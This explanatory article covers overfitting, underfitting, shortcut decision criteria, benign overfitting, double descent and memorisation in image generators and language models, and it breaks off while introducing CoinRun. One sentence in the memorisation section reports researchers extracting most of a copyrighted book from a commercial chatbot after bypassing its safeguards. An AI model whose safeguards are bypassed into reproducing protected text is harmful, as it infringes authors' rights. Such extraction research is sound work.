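# Overlearning, underlearning and unknown decision criteria in neural networks that make decisions

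## What are overlearning and underlearning?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match those answers. Nobody writes down the rule the network should use to decide. Hospitals use such networks to read scans, lenders to judge applicants, and carmakers to recognise pedestrians.

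Overlearning means fitting accidental features of the training data as if they were part of the pattern. Underlearning means failing to learn a pattern that the decision depends on, either for all cases or for one kind of case. Most researchers call these "overfitting" and "underfitting", but Reppen and Soner (2020), in *Bias-Variance Trade-off and Overlearning in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use "overlearning" for networks that make a series of decisions over time. A network may also decide by a criterion nobody has identified. This problem needs separate treatment because the measurements that detect overlearning and underlearning can miss it completely.

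### From an input to a decision

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) already called this a much-advertised use of neural networks, and described each applicant as a list of about twenty numbers covering income, debts, credit history and similar details.

The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into a fixed range. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last unit's output is the score.

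Suppose a single unit scores a loan applicant who has a debt figure of 0.8 and a job-stability figure of 0.5. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is −0.3, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 turns into a score of 0.69. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the lender predicts default and refuses the loan, but with a threshold of 0.75, the lender approves it. Choosing the threshold means judging which mistakes cost the lender more, and moving it changes decisions without changing the weights.

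Training works backwards from the mistakes. Suppose the records show that this applicant repaid, so that the right score was 0. The squared error is 0.69², or about 0.48. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out for each weight which direction would reduce the error, and moves the weight a small step that way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

With a step size of 1, the weights change from 2 and −1 to about 1.76 and −1.15, the constant changes from −0.3 to about −0.60, and the applicant's score falls to 0.56. In a network with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for all the weights at once. The procedure goes through all the examples this way, often many times.

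Training reduces error on the training data, but the lender wants generalisation, meaning good performance on cases that were not in that data, such as future applicants. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those as well, which is called the held-out test. They can then identify overlearning and underlearning from the two errors.

### A worked example

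Suppose that 30% of applicants truly default, that applicants with near-identical files behave identically, and that a clerical fault flips 10% of the labels at random. Such errors are usually called label noise. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 default and 700 repay. The fault mislabels 30 of the defaulters as repayers and 70 of the repayers as defaulters, so 270 + 70 = 340 files are labeled "default".

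Now compare three rules.

The copying rule finds the most similar file in the training data and repeats its label. It is never wrong on the training data, because there the most similar file is the file itself. A new applicant and the near-identical old one share the same true answer, so the copied label is counted as wrong when the fault affected one of their labels but not the other, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. (When the fault affected both, the two wrong labels match and the answer is counted as correct.) This agrees with a classic result by Cover and Hart. *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, by Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, restates that result as follows: as the data grow, the error of a label-copying rule tends to the average of 2η(1 − η), where η is the probability that a given case is labeled "yes". Here η is 0.9 for defaulters and 0.1 for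 everyone else, and both values give 0.18.

The true rule predicts default for exactly those who will default. Its predictions differ from the labels only where the fault made the labels wrong, which is in 10% of both the old and the new files.

"Always no" never predicts default, so it is wrong on every file labeled "default". These are 34% of the files, again in both sets.

| Rule | Training error | Held-out error | Gap |
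|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest label | 0% | 18% | 18 points |
| True rule | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Always "no" | 34% | 34% | 0 points |

A lender who looked only at training error would pick the copying rule, which has memorised every clerical mistake in the files. Its error is 18 points higher on new cases than on the training examples, which shows that it has overlearned. The "always no" rule has no such gap, but its high error on the training examples shows that it has underlearned.

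The level of held-out error is harder to interpret than the gap between training and held-out error. In this example, 10% is the lowest error any rule can achieve, because the remaining errors are in the labels. Outside invented examples, the developer isn't told this minimum, so a held-out error of 12% could mean a nearly perfect network or a poor one. Measured against the truth instead of the labels, the copying rule is wrong 10% of the time, the true rule is never wrong, and "always no" is wrong 30% of the time.

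How big a gap counts as overlearning depends partly on the definition. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting* (Bashir, Montañez and colleagues, 2020) starts from a strict definition, which counts any gap where the true error is higher than the training error. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, reserves the word for a large gap, which is more useful in practice because most networks do at least slightly better on the examples they have seen. Bashir and colleagues also prove that no program can correctly tell, for every learning algorithm and dataset, whether the algorithm will overfit. Their proof builds an algorithm that memorises its data only if some other program eventually stops running, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. This result is about arbitrary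 algorithms, so it is still possible to train one particular network and measure the gap.

The copying rule and "always no" are the two extremes of a rule that takes a majority vote among the k most similar files. With k = 1, it is the copying rule. With k = 3, counting a training file among its own neighbours, the training error rises to 9% and the held-out error falls to about 12%, because one flipped label can no longer decide the answer alone. With k equal to the whole training set, the vote is the same for every file, and since 66% of the labels are "no", the rule becomes "always no". The best k is somewhere in between, and finding it is most of the practical work.

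### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians have a formula for this dial, and Geman and colleagues set it out for neural networks. Write y for the label, x for the input, and f(x; D) for the output of the network that results from training on a dataset D. E[y | x] is the average label among cases with input x, and E_D is an average over all the training sets that might have turned up. For a given x, the expected squared error is then the sum of three terms:

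- squared bias: (E_D[f(x; D)] − E[y | x])²
- variance: E_D[(f(x; D) − E_D[f(x; D)])²]
- noise: E[(y − E[y | x])²]

If we train the same kind of network afresh on a hundred different samples, bias is how far the average of the hundred outputs lies from the right value. Variance is how much the outputs differ. Noise is the part of the label that the input does not determine, and no network can remove it.

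If the labels are 1 for "default" and 0 for "repaid", the squared error of a yes-or-no answer is simply its error rate, so the three rules from the example split exactly:

| Rule | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest label | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| True rule | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always "no" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The copying rule is right on average. Its trouble is that each answer hangs on one label, and that label could easily have come out the other way. "Always no" gives the same answer whatever the sample, so it has no variance, but it misses the average label by 0.9 for defaulters and by 0.1 for the rest, and 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. (The true rule has a trace of bias only because it answers a flat 1 or 0 where the average label is 0.9 or 0.1.)

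Overlearning is mostly a variance problem and underlearning mostly a bias problem, and the usual ways of lowering one raise the other. Geman and colleagues showed this by training small networks to separate two classes on either side of a wavy line. They repeated the training on many independent samples of 100 examples and measured bias and variance directly. When the line separated the classes cleanly, a network with 15 hidden units (units between the input and the output) did best. When the classes overlapped near the line, a network with a single hidden unit did best. The larger network could follow the line more closely in both cases, but when the classes overlapped it also fitted the ambiguous labels.

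### What the standard remedies change

More data reduces overlearning by lowering variance, but only if the rule pools the data. The copying rule is still wrong 18% of the time with unlimited files, because it uses only one of them for each decision. The error rate falls to 10% if the rule takes a vote among neighbours instead, provided that the number of neighbours grows with the dataset but more slowly than the dataset does. More data does not help "always no", which would still be wrong 34% of the time after a million files.

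For the networks that process language, data is also the remedy in shortest supply. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing spent on training grows fourfold. Developers respond by running the same text through the network several times. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of language models to find out what the repetition costs. They start from an established formula for held-out loss, the usual error measure for text prediction, which adds up a floor that no training removes, a cost for having too small a network and a cost for having too little data. (The resemblance to noise, bias and variance is hard to miss.) To this they add a penalty for repetition, in its simplest form

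P × R × N / U

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of weights, U the amount of unique text and P a constant fitted to the results. Repeated text still teaches the network something, but the penalty keeps growing, and it grows faster for large networks on small datasets. Past some point another pass makes the held-out loss worse.

A weight penalty, or weight decay, counters overlearning by constraining the network. It adds a term for large weights to the error that training tries to reduce, typically a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Small weights make the function smoother, so it cannot bend sharply around one odd label. This lowers variance but adds some bias. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising λ from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut their constant P by about 70%. Kim and colleagues, working with a deliberately small collection of text, found that the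 best setting for their largest networks was over 30 times the standard one. Without that setting, a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, but with it, loss fell steadily as the networks grew. In Lovelace and colleagues' fits, however, the stronger penalty does better than the standard one only above a certain amount of compute, presumably because below it there is little overlearning to prevent and the extra bias only does harm. At ordinary strengths, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, the penalty doesn't stop a network from fitting every training label, so its benefits may come partly from some other effect.

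Early stopping limits the time a network has to learn accidental patterns in its training data. Geman and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on handwritten digits after flipping a fifth of the pixels at random. The total error on digits outside the training set was lowest after about 100 training steps. After that, the network kept improving on the training data but got worse on other digits. Early stopping relies on the tendency of networks to fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. In the lending example, an ideally timed stop would leave the training error near 10% because the network would not yet have learned the clerical mistakes. According to Dive into Deep Learning, early stopping helps little when the labels are clean and the classes are separable. It matters most when the outcome itself is uncertain, such as when predicting which patients will die.

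One can also reduce the variance by averaging several networks that differ only in their random starting points and the order of their examples. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an average of three networks achieved a lower loss than the best they projected for a single network of unlimited size. Large groups worked best when their members individually overfitted more, since the members' random errors partly cancel.

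To reduce underlearning, developers can use a larger network, train it for longer, weaken the regularisation penalty, or supply inputs that contain the relevant information. Some very large networks fit every training label and still generalise well, so a perfect fit to the training data does not always indicate overlearning.

Developers choose all these settings using validation data, a further set of examples outside the training data. They use the network's results on these examples to decide when to stop training and how strong to make the penalty. The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes three kinds of data. Training data is used to fit the learnable parameters. Validation data is used to tune the other parameters, partly "to prevent underfitting or overfitting". Testing data is used to evaluate the system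 independently before it goes on the market.

The law has good reason to separate validation data from test data. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the lowest validation error has chosen it partly because of luck, so that error makes the network look better than it is. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* therefore tell students to choose the model on validation data, report its error on the test set, and avoid trying many alternatives on the test set. When examples are scarce, developers can use cross-validation, in which they leave out one example or batch at a time, train on the rest, test on what was left out and pool the results.

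### When the cases change

A held-out test uses examples from the same source as the training data. This makes the comparison fair, but it also limits the test, because the examples include no distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a network was trained on and the cases it is used on.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision network trained on daytime images and used at night. In label shift, the proportions of the answers change. If a recession raised the share of true defaulters from 30% to 60%, the error of "always no" would rise from 34% to 58%, while that of the true rule would stay at 10%. In concept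 shift, the right answer for the same input changes. A language model from before 2023 may still give Paris Saint-Germain as the footballer Lionel Messi's club, which was once correct.

Accuracy can fall sharply on data from a new source. *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image networks, took a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The network still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases and ranked sick people above healthy ones quite well, but it misclassified about four in ten healthy people as sick. Much of this seems to be due to a threshold that no longer suited the scores. A skin cancer network's accuracy fell from 81.7% on data from Vienna to 65.2% on data from Barcelona, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Drops vary, and some hospital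 networks lose only a point or two, but performance was lower on outside data in all six studies that *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies had tested on outside data.

### A criterion nobody knows

A network's decision criterion consists of the input features that actually determine its output and the rule it applies to them. Training selects weights based on the outputs they produce, and it does not record the criterion.

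The lender's files might also contain a branch code. Suppose that, by an accident of how the bank sorted its customers, every true defaulter applied through branch 7 and nobody else did. The rule "predict default for branch 7" then gives the same answer as the true rule on every file the bank holds. Its training and held-out errors are both 10%, so there is no gap between them, and neither can go any lower. If the bank then starts taking online applications, which have no branch code, the rule will, without warning, predict "no default" for all of them.

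Unknown decision criteria are a different kind of failure from overlearning and underlearning, which concern how often a network is wrong and so can be found by counting errors. An error count depends only on outputs, so two rules that give the same outputs on the same files get the same count, even if they use different criteria. A bigger held-out test from the same bank would not fix this.

Something like branch 7 occurs in practice. *Integrating Genomics, Radiomics, and Pathomics in Oncology*, a review of cancer research, warns that models can fit "institutional signatures", the marks that a hospital's scanners and staining methods leave on its images. The World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* (2021) uses the term "overinterpretation" for networks making confident predictions from details that mean nothing to a human. Such a criterion is a shortcut when it works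 on the available data but isn't the intended one.

An unknown criterion isn't necessarily a bad one. The lender's network may have found the true rule, in which case nothing is wrong with its decisions. But the people who rely on it can't tell from the two error figures, and the standard remedies don't settle the question. More files from the same bank carry the same branch codes, and so does the validation set. A weight penalty might even favour the branch rule, which needs only one input, while the true rule may need a dozen. To learn which rule the network uses, someone has to find files in which the branch code and the truth disagree, or find out what inside the network produces the score.

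## Is a network that fits its training data perfectly dangerous?

Some very large networks fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. The copying rule in the loan example also fits every training label, including the clerical mistakes, but it gets 18% of new files wrong. Textbooks long treated every perfect fit as a case of this kind, and *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes one that calls such fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all". The important question is why a perfect fit is nearly harmless in some settings and ruinous in others.

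### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this question hard to avoid with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They trained standard image networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random class and nothing else changed. In the copy, a picture of a frog is as likely to be labeled "truck" as "frog", so learning the labels can't help a network classify a new picture.

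| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |

Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time. The networks had memorised 50,000 meaningless labels, which took only a small constant factor longer than learning the real ones. They also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, with no settings adjusted for the task.

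This means that an argument linking training error to true error doesn't apply to these networks. If a set of possible rules is too limited to fit random labels, but one of its rules fits the real labels, there is probably a real pattern in them. Statisticians measure this limitation with quantities such as Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the best rule in the set can match random yes-or-no labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A low value guarantees a small gap between training error and true error, but a value of 1 gives no guarantee, and the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested have values close to 1. No measure of capacity alone could explain the gap anyway, because the Inception network has the same capacity in both rows of the table, but its gap is 14 points in one and 90 in the other.

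*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 paper on what the experiment implies, rules out the possibility that training only ever explores a small, simple part of what a network could represent. If that were so, training on random labels should have produced a high training error, and it didn't.

Weight penalties and similar remedies don't explain the good test results either. Adding a weight penalty and randomly cropping the training images raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%, and several networks could still memorise random labels with a weight penalty.

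### Double descent

As a model grows, its error on new cases often rises to a peak and then falls again. This also contradicts the textbook account, which predicts that the error keeps rising as the model grows past the size at which it can fit all its training data. The pattern has been called double descent since 2019, but it is older than the name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) collects earlier examples, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern back a further three decades and notes that it also occurs in linear models.

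How this works is easiest to see in linear models, where everything can be calculated. In this example, there are 100 training examples, each with p independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. The right answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance 1. The squares of the true weights add up to 5, which is the signal strength. The excess error is the expected squared error on a new case minus the part due to noise in that case's answer. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 5.

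With far fewer than 100 inputs, one set of weights fits best, and its predictions come close to the training answers without matching them all. When p reaches 100, exactly one set of weights matches every answer, and these weights are usually huge because they have to reproduce the noise as well. Beyond 100 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. As inputs are added, the fit can be spread over more weights, so the weights shrink and noise in the training answers affects predictions for new cases less.

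Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived exact formulas. After subtracting the noise in the new answer, and writing n for the number of examples, σ² for the noise variance and r² for the signal strength, the excess error is

- σ² × p / (n − p − 1) when p is at most n − 2
- r² × (1 − n/p) + σ² × n / (p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2

and it is infinite in between. For the case above:

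| Inputs | Error from lost signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| 180 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

With 1,000 inputs, the noise adds almost no error, even though the model has fitted all of it. But 100 examples can determine the weights in only 100 of the 1,000 directions, so the model misses 90% of the signal and does barely better than always predicting zero. The second descent reaches its lowest error, about 3.5, near 180 inputs, still well above the small model's 1.0. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that with inputs like these and no relevant inputs left out, the lowest error always comes before the peak.

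The table is a little unfair to large models, because each row is a separate problem in which the available inputs contain the whole signal. Belkin and colleagues also studied a single problem with 100 relevant inputs, 40 examples and little noise, where the model uses a random selection of the inputs, so a small model leaves out most of the signal. The total error is 1.04 with no inputs and 0.67 with all 100, the lowest on the curve. If someone knew which inputs mattered most and added those first, the best model would again have fewer inputs than examples. Large models that fit perfectly therefore have the advantage when useful information is scattered over many weak inputs and nobody knows how to choose among them, as is plausibly the case with photographs and text.

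The peak also means that more data can make a model worse, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) points out. By the formulas above, a model with 110 inputs has an excess error of about 3.6 with 50 examples, 11.6 with 100 and 1.2 with 200.

Most developers will never see this peak. Hastie and colleagues found that when the inputs are independent, a well-chosen weight penalty beats the minimum-norm fit at every model size. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that ordinary precautions such as early stopping usually remove double descent, and note that it generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size. Double descent mainly shows that counting weights is a poor way to judge how complicated a trained model is.

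### Where the noise goes

Bartlett and colleagues worked out when a minimum-norm linear fit can absorb noisy labels and still predict almost as well as possible. It needs a few input directions with high variance, which can carry the signal, and a very large number of directions with low variance, where the noise can hide. Up to constant factors, the damage from noise is

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones: the square of their summed variances, divided by the sum of their squared variances. So k must be much smaller than the number of examples and R much larger. The total variance, measured relative to the strongest direction, must also be small compared with n, or the fit loses the signal. Independent standard inputs fail on this last point, since 1,000 of them have a total variance of 1,000, ten times the number of examples.

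A modified version of the example meets the conditions. Five inputs with variance 1 carry the whole signal, again of strength 5, and 100,000 other inputs have variance 0.0001 and no bearing on the answer. The minimum-norm fit still reproduces all 100 noisy answers exactly, but its excess error is only about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a fit that uses just the five relevant inputs. Each training example has its own pattern across the low-variance inputs, and the fit stores the noise in that example's answer as small weights on that pattern. A new case has a different pattern, so those weights hardly affect its prediction. The low-variance inputs act much like a weight penalty, shrinking the five important weights by about 9%.

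Counting on real data to have this structure would be risky. Bartlett and colleagues found that when the number of input dimensions is infinite and their variances stay fixed, only a narrow range of variance patterns qualifies. The range is much wider when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that the answer can be very different for Gaussian (bell-shaped) and non-Gaussian inputs, even in well-studied cases, so a proof for Gaussian data may not hold for other data.

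### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

"Benign overfitting" has a precise meaning, but people often use the term too broadly. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by what happens to their error on new cases as the training data grow without limit.

| Kind | Error with unlimited data | A method that fits perfectly and behaves this way |
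|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest any rule can achieve | a local average that gives unlimited weight to an exact match |
| Tempered | above the lowest, but better than chance | the copying rule |
| Catastrophic | no better than chance, or infinite for squared error | least squares with as many inputs as examples |

Ordinary networks that fit noisy labels perfectly seem to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from vehicles after flipping various shares of the labels. The more labels they flipped, the more errors the network made on correctly labelled test images, and extra training data didn't remove the effect. In their classification experiments, each additional percentage point of flipped labels eventually lowered accuracy by about one point. The copying rule follows the same pattern, getting the true label wrong 10% of the time when 10% of the training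 labels are flipped. When the researchers stopped training early, the networks came close to being benign.

This fits with Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, since most proofs of benign overfitting assume that the data have more dimensions than examples. Mallinar and colleagues kept the task fixed and increased the number of examples, which is closer to what developers do. However, their datasets were of moderate size, and they leave open whether perfectly fitted networks are benign or catastrophic on any realistic tasks.

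### Networks that memorise and generalise at once

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They gave the networks half of all possible sums, with up to 80% of the answers replaced by wrong ones. The networks memorised the wrong answers, and with 80% of the answers wrong, they did poorly on new sums. The correct rule for modular addition has a known form made of waves, so Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights. The network then got nearly all new sums right, which showed that it had learned the rule but that the weights storing the wrong answers had been interfering with it.

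That is encouraging, but the method depends on knowing what form the right rule takes. Nobody has a formula for one in credit or radiology, so for now a hospital couldn't clean up its network this way. Liu and Lu also tried a general method, which sorts whole units into those that generalise and those that memorise, but it worked less well because most units do some of both.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. All three ended up fitting the correct and incorrect labels about equally well. In the largest, the error measure on test images rose while the network was learning the wrong labels, then began to fall after about 7,000 passes through the data. This later fall did not occur in the two smaller networks. Kubo and colleagues call the largest network's final state benign,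 but only in a loose sense, because they don't show that it reached the lowest possible error.

The two studies had different findings on the order of learning, which matters for early stopping. Kubo and colleagues found that networks learn correct labels first, as most earlier work had. Liu and Lu found that networks learned wrong labels slightly faster at the very start, both in modular arithmetic and on handwritten digits. The difference may be due to batch size, since Liu and Lu updated the weights using all the examples at once, whereas Kubo and colleagues used batches of 512. A developer who relies on early stopping should check that it works in their own set-up.

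### Image generators

A perfect fit is much more dangerous for diffusion models, which generate images, even though their training looks like an ordinary prediction problem, where overfitting can be benign. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

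Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, proved that a diffusion model can't have both a very low training error and a low true error unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. This is because the perfect solution to the training task steers every noisy image back towards the training images, so it can generate nothing else. The researchers also trained image generators of increasing size on part of CIFAR-10 until training had converged. The smallest produced poor images, larger ones produced good new images, and the largest produced copies of training images.

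Farghly and colleagues found a U-shaped error curve with no second descent. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) did find one in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, using small greyscale photographs of faces. The difference comes from how many noisy versions of each image the network is trained on. In simple models, the peak occurs when the number of weights is proportional to the number of images times the number of noisy versions. Standard training uses about 2,000 versions per image, so the peak appears only in enormous models, but the damage starts in much smaller ones, once the number of weights is comparable to the number of images. After the peak, the error settles above its earlier minimum.

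The two papers agree on the practical point that training an image generator to a perfect fit makes it worse. Model size is not the cause, since in Urfin and colleagues' experiments, large models with early stopping did better than models of any size without it.

### What large language models memorise

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and their average training error stays well above zero because most text is unpredictable. They can still memorise particular passages, and this can't be detected from the average training error.

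In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues used a method close to the random-label experiment to measure how much a model can store. They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern, and counted how much information the models retained. The models retained about 3.6 bits per weight, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion weights. On real text, models memorised until they reached this capacity. When there was more data than they could store, they memorised less of each text and began to generalise.

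The average doesn't show how much memorisation varies between texts. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *1984* almost entirely. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial systems and recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. They recovered about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced 4% before it refused to continue. These models are no longer current, but the results show that a system in public use can contain nearly all of a book.

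Feldman argued in 2020 that a good learner sometimes has to memorise, because real data include many kinds of case that occur only once. Suppose the bank has a single file from a lighthouse keeper who is paid once a year, and no other file has any information about such people. If the network memorises the label, its prediction for the next such applicant is right 90% of the time, since 10% of labels are wrong. If it ignores the file and predicts repayment, as it does for most applicants, it is right 70% of the time. Memorising gives better predictions as long as fewer than 30% of labels are wrong.

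The same ability to memorize does harm when the rare item is a clerical error, or a private detail such as a patient's address that the model might repeat to a stranger. It also makes test scores unreliable when the test questions were in the training data, because a high score may only show that the model memorized the answers.

### What a developer can infer from zero training error

Zero training error alone shows that the network was large enough to store the answers and that training ran long enough. It is not evidence of a real pattern in the data, because Zhang and colleagues' networks also reached zero training error on labels that had no pattern.

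Training error is more informative if the developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong. Suppose the bank rechecks a sample of its files and estimates that 10% are mislabelled. A network with zero training error must have learned all of the wrong labels. Even a network with 4% training error must have learned the wrong labels for at least 6% of the files. In one of Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, error on new cases began to rise just when training error fell below the noise level. The bank's developer therefore has good reason to use early stopping.

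A high training error doesn't prove that a network has underlearned. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) constructs a linear problem with one useful input direction and 50,000 irrelevant ones. Fitting 500 examples perfectly cuts the test error to about a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. Another way of combining the examples reaches about the same test error with only about 15 of them, but its error on those 15 is far higher than the error from always predicting zero. The problem is artificial and has no noise, so it is more a caution against inferring underlearning from a high training error than a description of typical networks.

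The held-out test remains the better guide to how often a classifier will be wrong, but it gives an average, which may not show whom the memorised mistakes affect. If the bank's network has memorised a clerical error that records a reliable borrower as having defaulted, the error mainly harms the few applicants whose files look most like that borrower's. They may be refused loans, and the overall error rate will hardly change.

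## What does overlearning do to a network that chooses actions?

A network that approves or refuses loans makes one decision per applicant, but other networks make a series of decisions about the same case. Suppose the lender also has a network that sets each borrower's credit limit every month, and trains it on two-year histories of past borrowers. One borrower lost her job in month 14. In use, a network would have to set her limit for month 13 without knowing she would lose her job. But training replays the same history thousands of times, so the network can learn to recognise her from an early detail, such as an income of exactly £2,413.77, and cut her limit just before the job loss.

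A classifier that memorises a label has stored the answer to a case whose outcome is already known. The credit-limit network has instead learned to choose actions using events that come later in its training data. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) can do this in real use, because those events haven't happened yet. The network's training results can therefore be better than any policy could achieve in use.

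### Acting on the future

Reppen and Soner proved that this happens whenever the network is large enough. In their set-up, random events arrive one at a time, and the policy chooses each action from the current state and the latest event. The total cost of policy a on history Z is ℓ(a, Z), and the aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected cost, v*. Nobody can compute the expectation directly, so training minimises the average cost over n recorded or simulated histories.

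Their theorem assumes that no two histories share the same value at the same time step. As the network grows, its lowest possible training cost then approaches

(1/n) × Σᵢ min over α of ℓ(α, Zᵢ)

where α is a fixed sequence of actions. In other words, every history gets the actions that are best for it in hindsight. As n grows, this average ends up no higher than the expected cost of a policy that sees the whole future, which is below v* in any non-trivial problem.

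One of their examples is a factory that sees the first part of its demand, decides how much to produce, and then sees the rest. The cost is the squared difference between total demand and production. If the second part varies independently with a standard deviation of 10, the best feasible policy has an expected cost of 100. A large network can memorise the total for every training history and reach a cost of zero on those histories. If it then forecasts the second part of a new history by copying it from the most similar old one, its expected cost is about 200, because the second part varies in both the old history and the new one.

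Reppen and Soner also proved a reassuring result for large samples. If costs lie between −c and c, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the training cost of a large enough network differs from v* by at most

2r + 2c × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) + ε

Here r is the Rademacher complexity of the costs that the network's possible policies produce, and ε can be as small as one likes if the network is large enough. The bound for the cost on new histories is about twice as large. With c = 1, δ = 5% and 100,000 histories, the middle term is about 0.009, so the bound depends almost entirely on r, which grows with the network and shrinks with more data. The two results are compatible because they take the limits in a different order. The network overlearns if it grows while the data stay fixed, but its training cost and true cost converge if the data grow while the network stays fixed.

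To measure the effect, Reppen and Soner trained small networks to invest in several stocks over two periods. They made the first period's returns useless for predicting the second's, so the best policy ignores them and always makes the same investment. The table compares the networks with that policy. It measures performance as the guaranteed amount of cash an investor would value as much as the uncertain result of investing.

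| Stocks | Training histories | Training stopped | On training histories | On new histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | early | 0.5% better | 0.9% worse |
| 100 | 100,000 | early | 10.1% better | 13.5% worse |
| 100 | 100,000 | after 100 passes | 25.8% better | 85.7% worse |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | early | 0.5% better | 0.6% worse |

Histories are easier to tell apart with 100 stocks than with 10, and this affects overlearning more than the number of weights does. When Reppen and Soner gave the 10-stock network as many weights as the 100-stock one, the gap between its results on training data and on new data was only about 4 percentage points, compared with 24 for the 100-stock network.

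Developers with a simulator can avoid most of the problem by generating new histories throughout training. The lender can't do this with its real borrowers, and a simulator built from their records is only as accurate as its model of how borrowers behave.

### How many game levels an agent needs

In reinforcement learning, a network (called an agent) acts in an environment, and training strengthens actions that lead to more reward. Researchers long tested agents on the same games they had trained them on, which can't reveal overlearning. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to test agents on different levels from the ones they trained on. A program generates each level from a random number. The agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and gets its only reward for reaching a coin at the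 far right.

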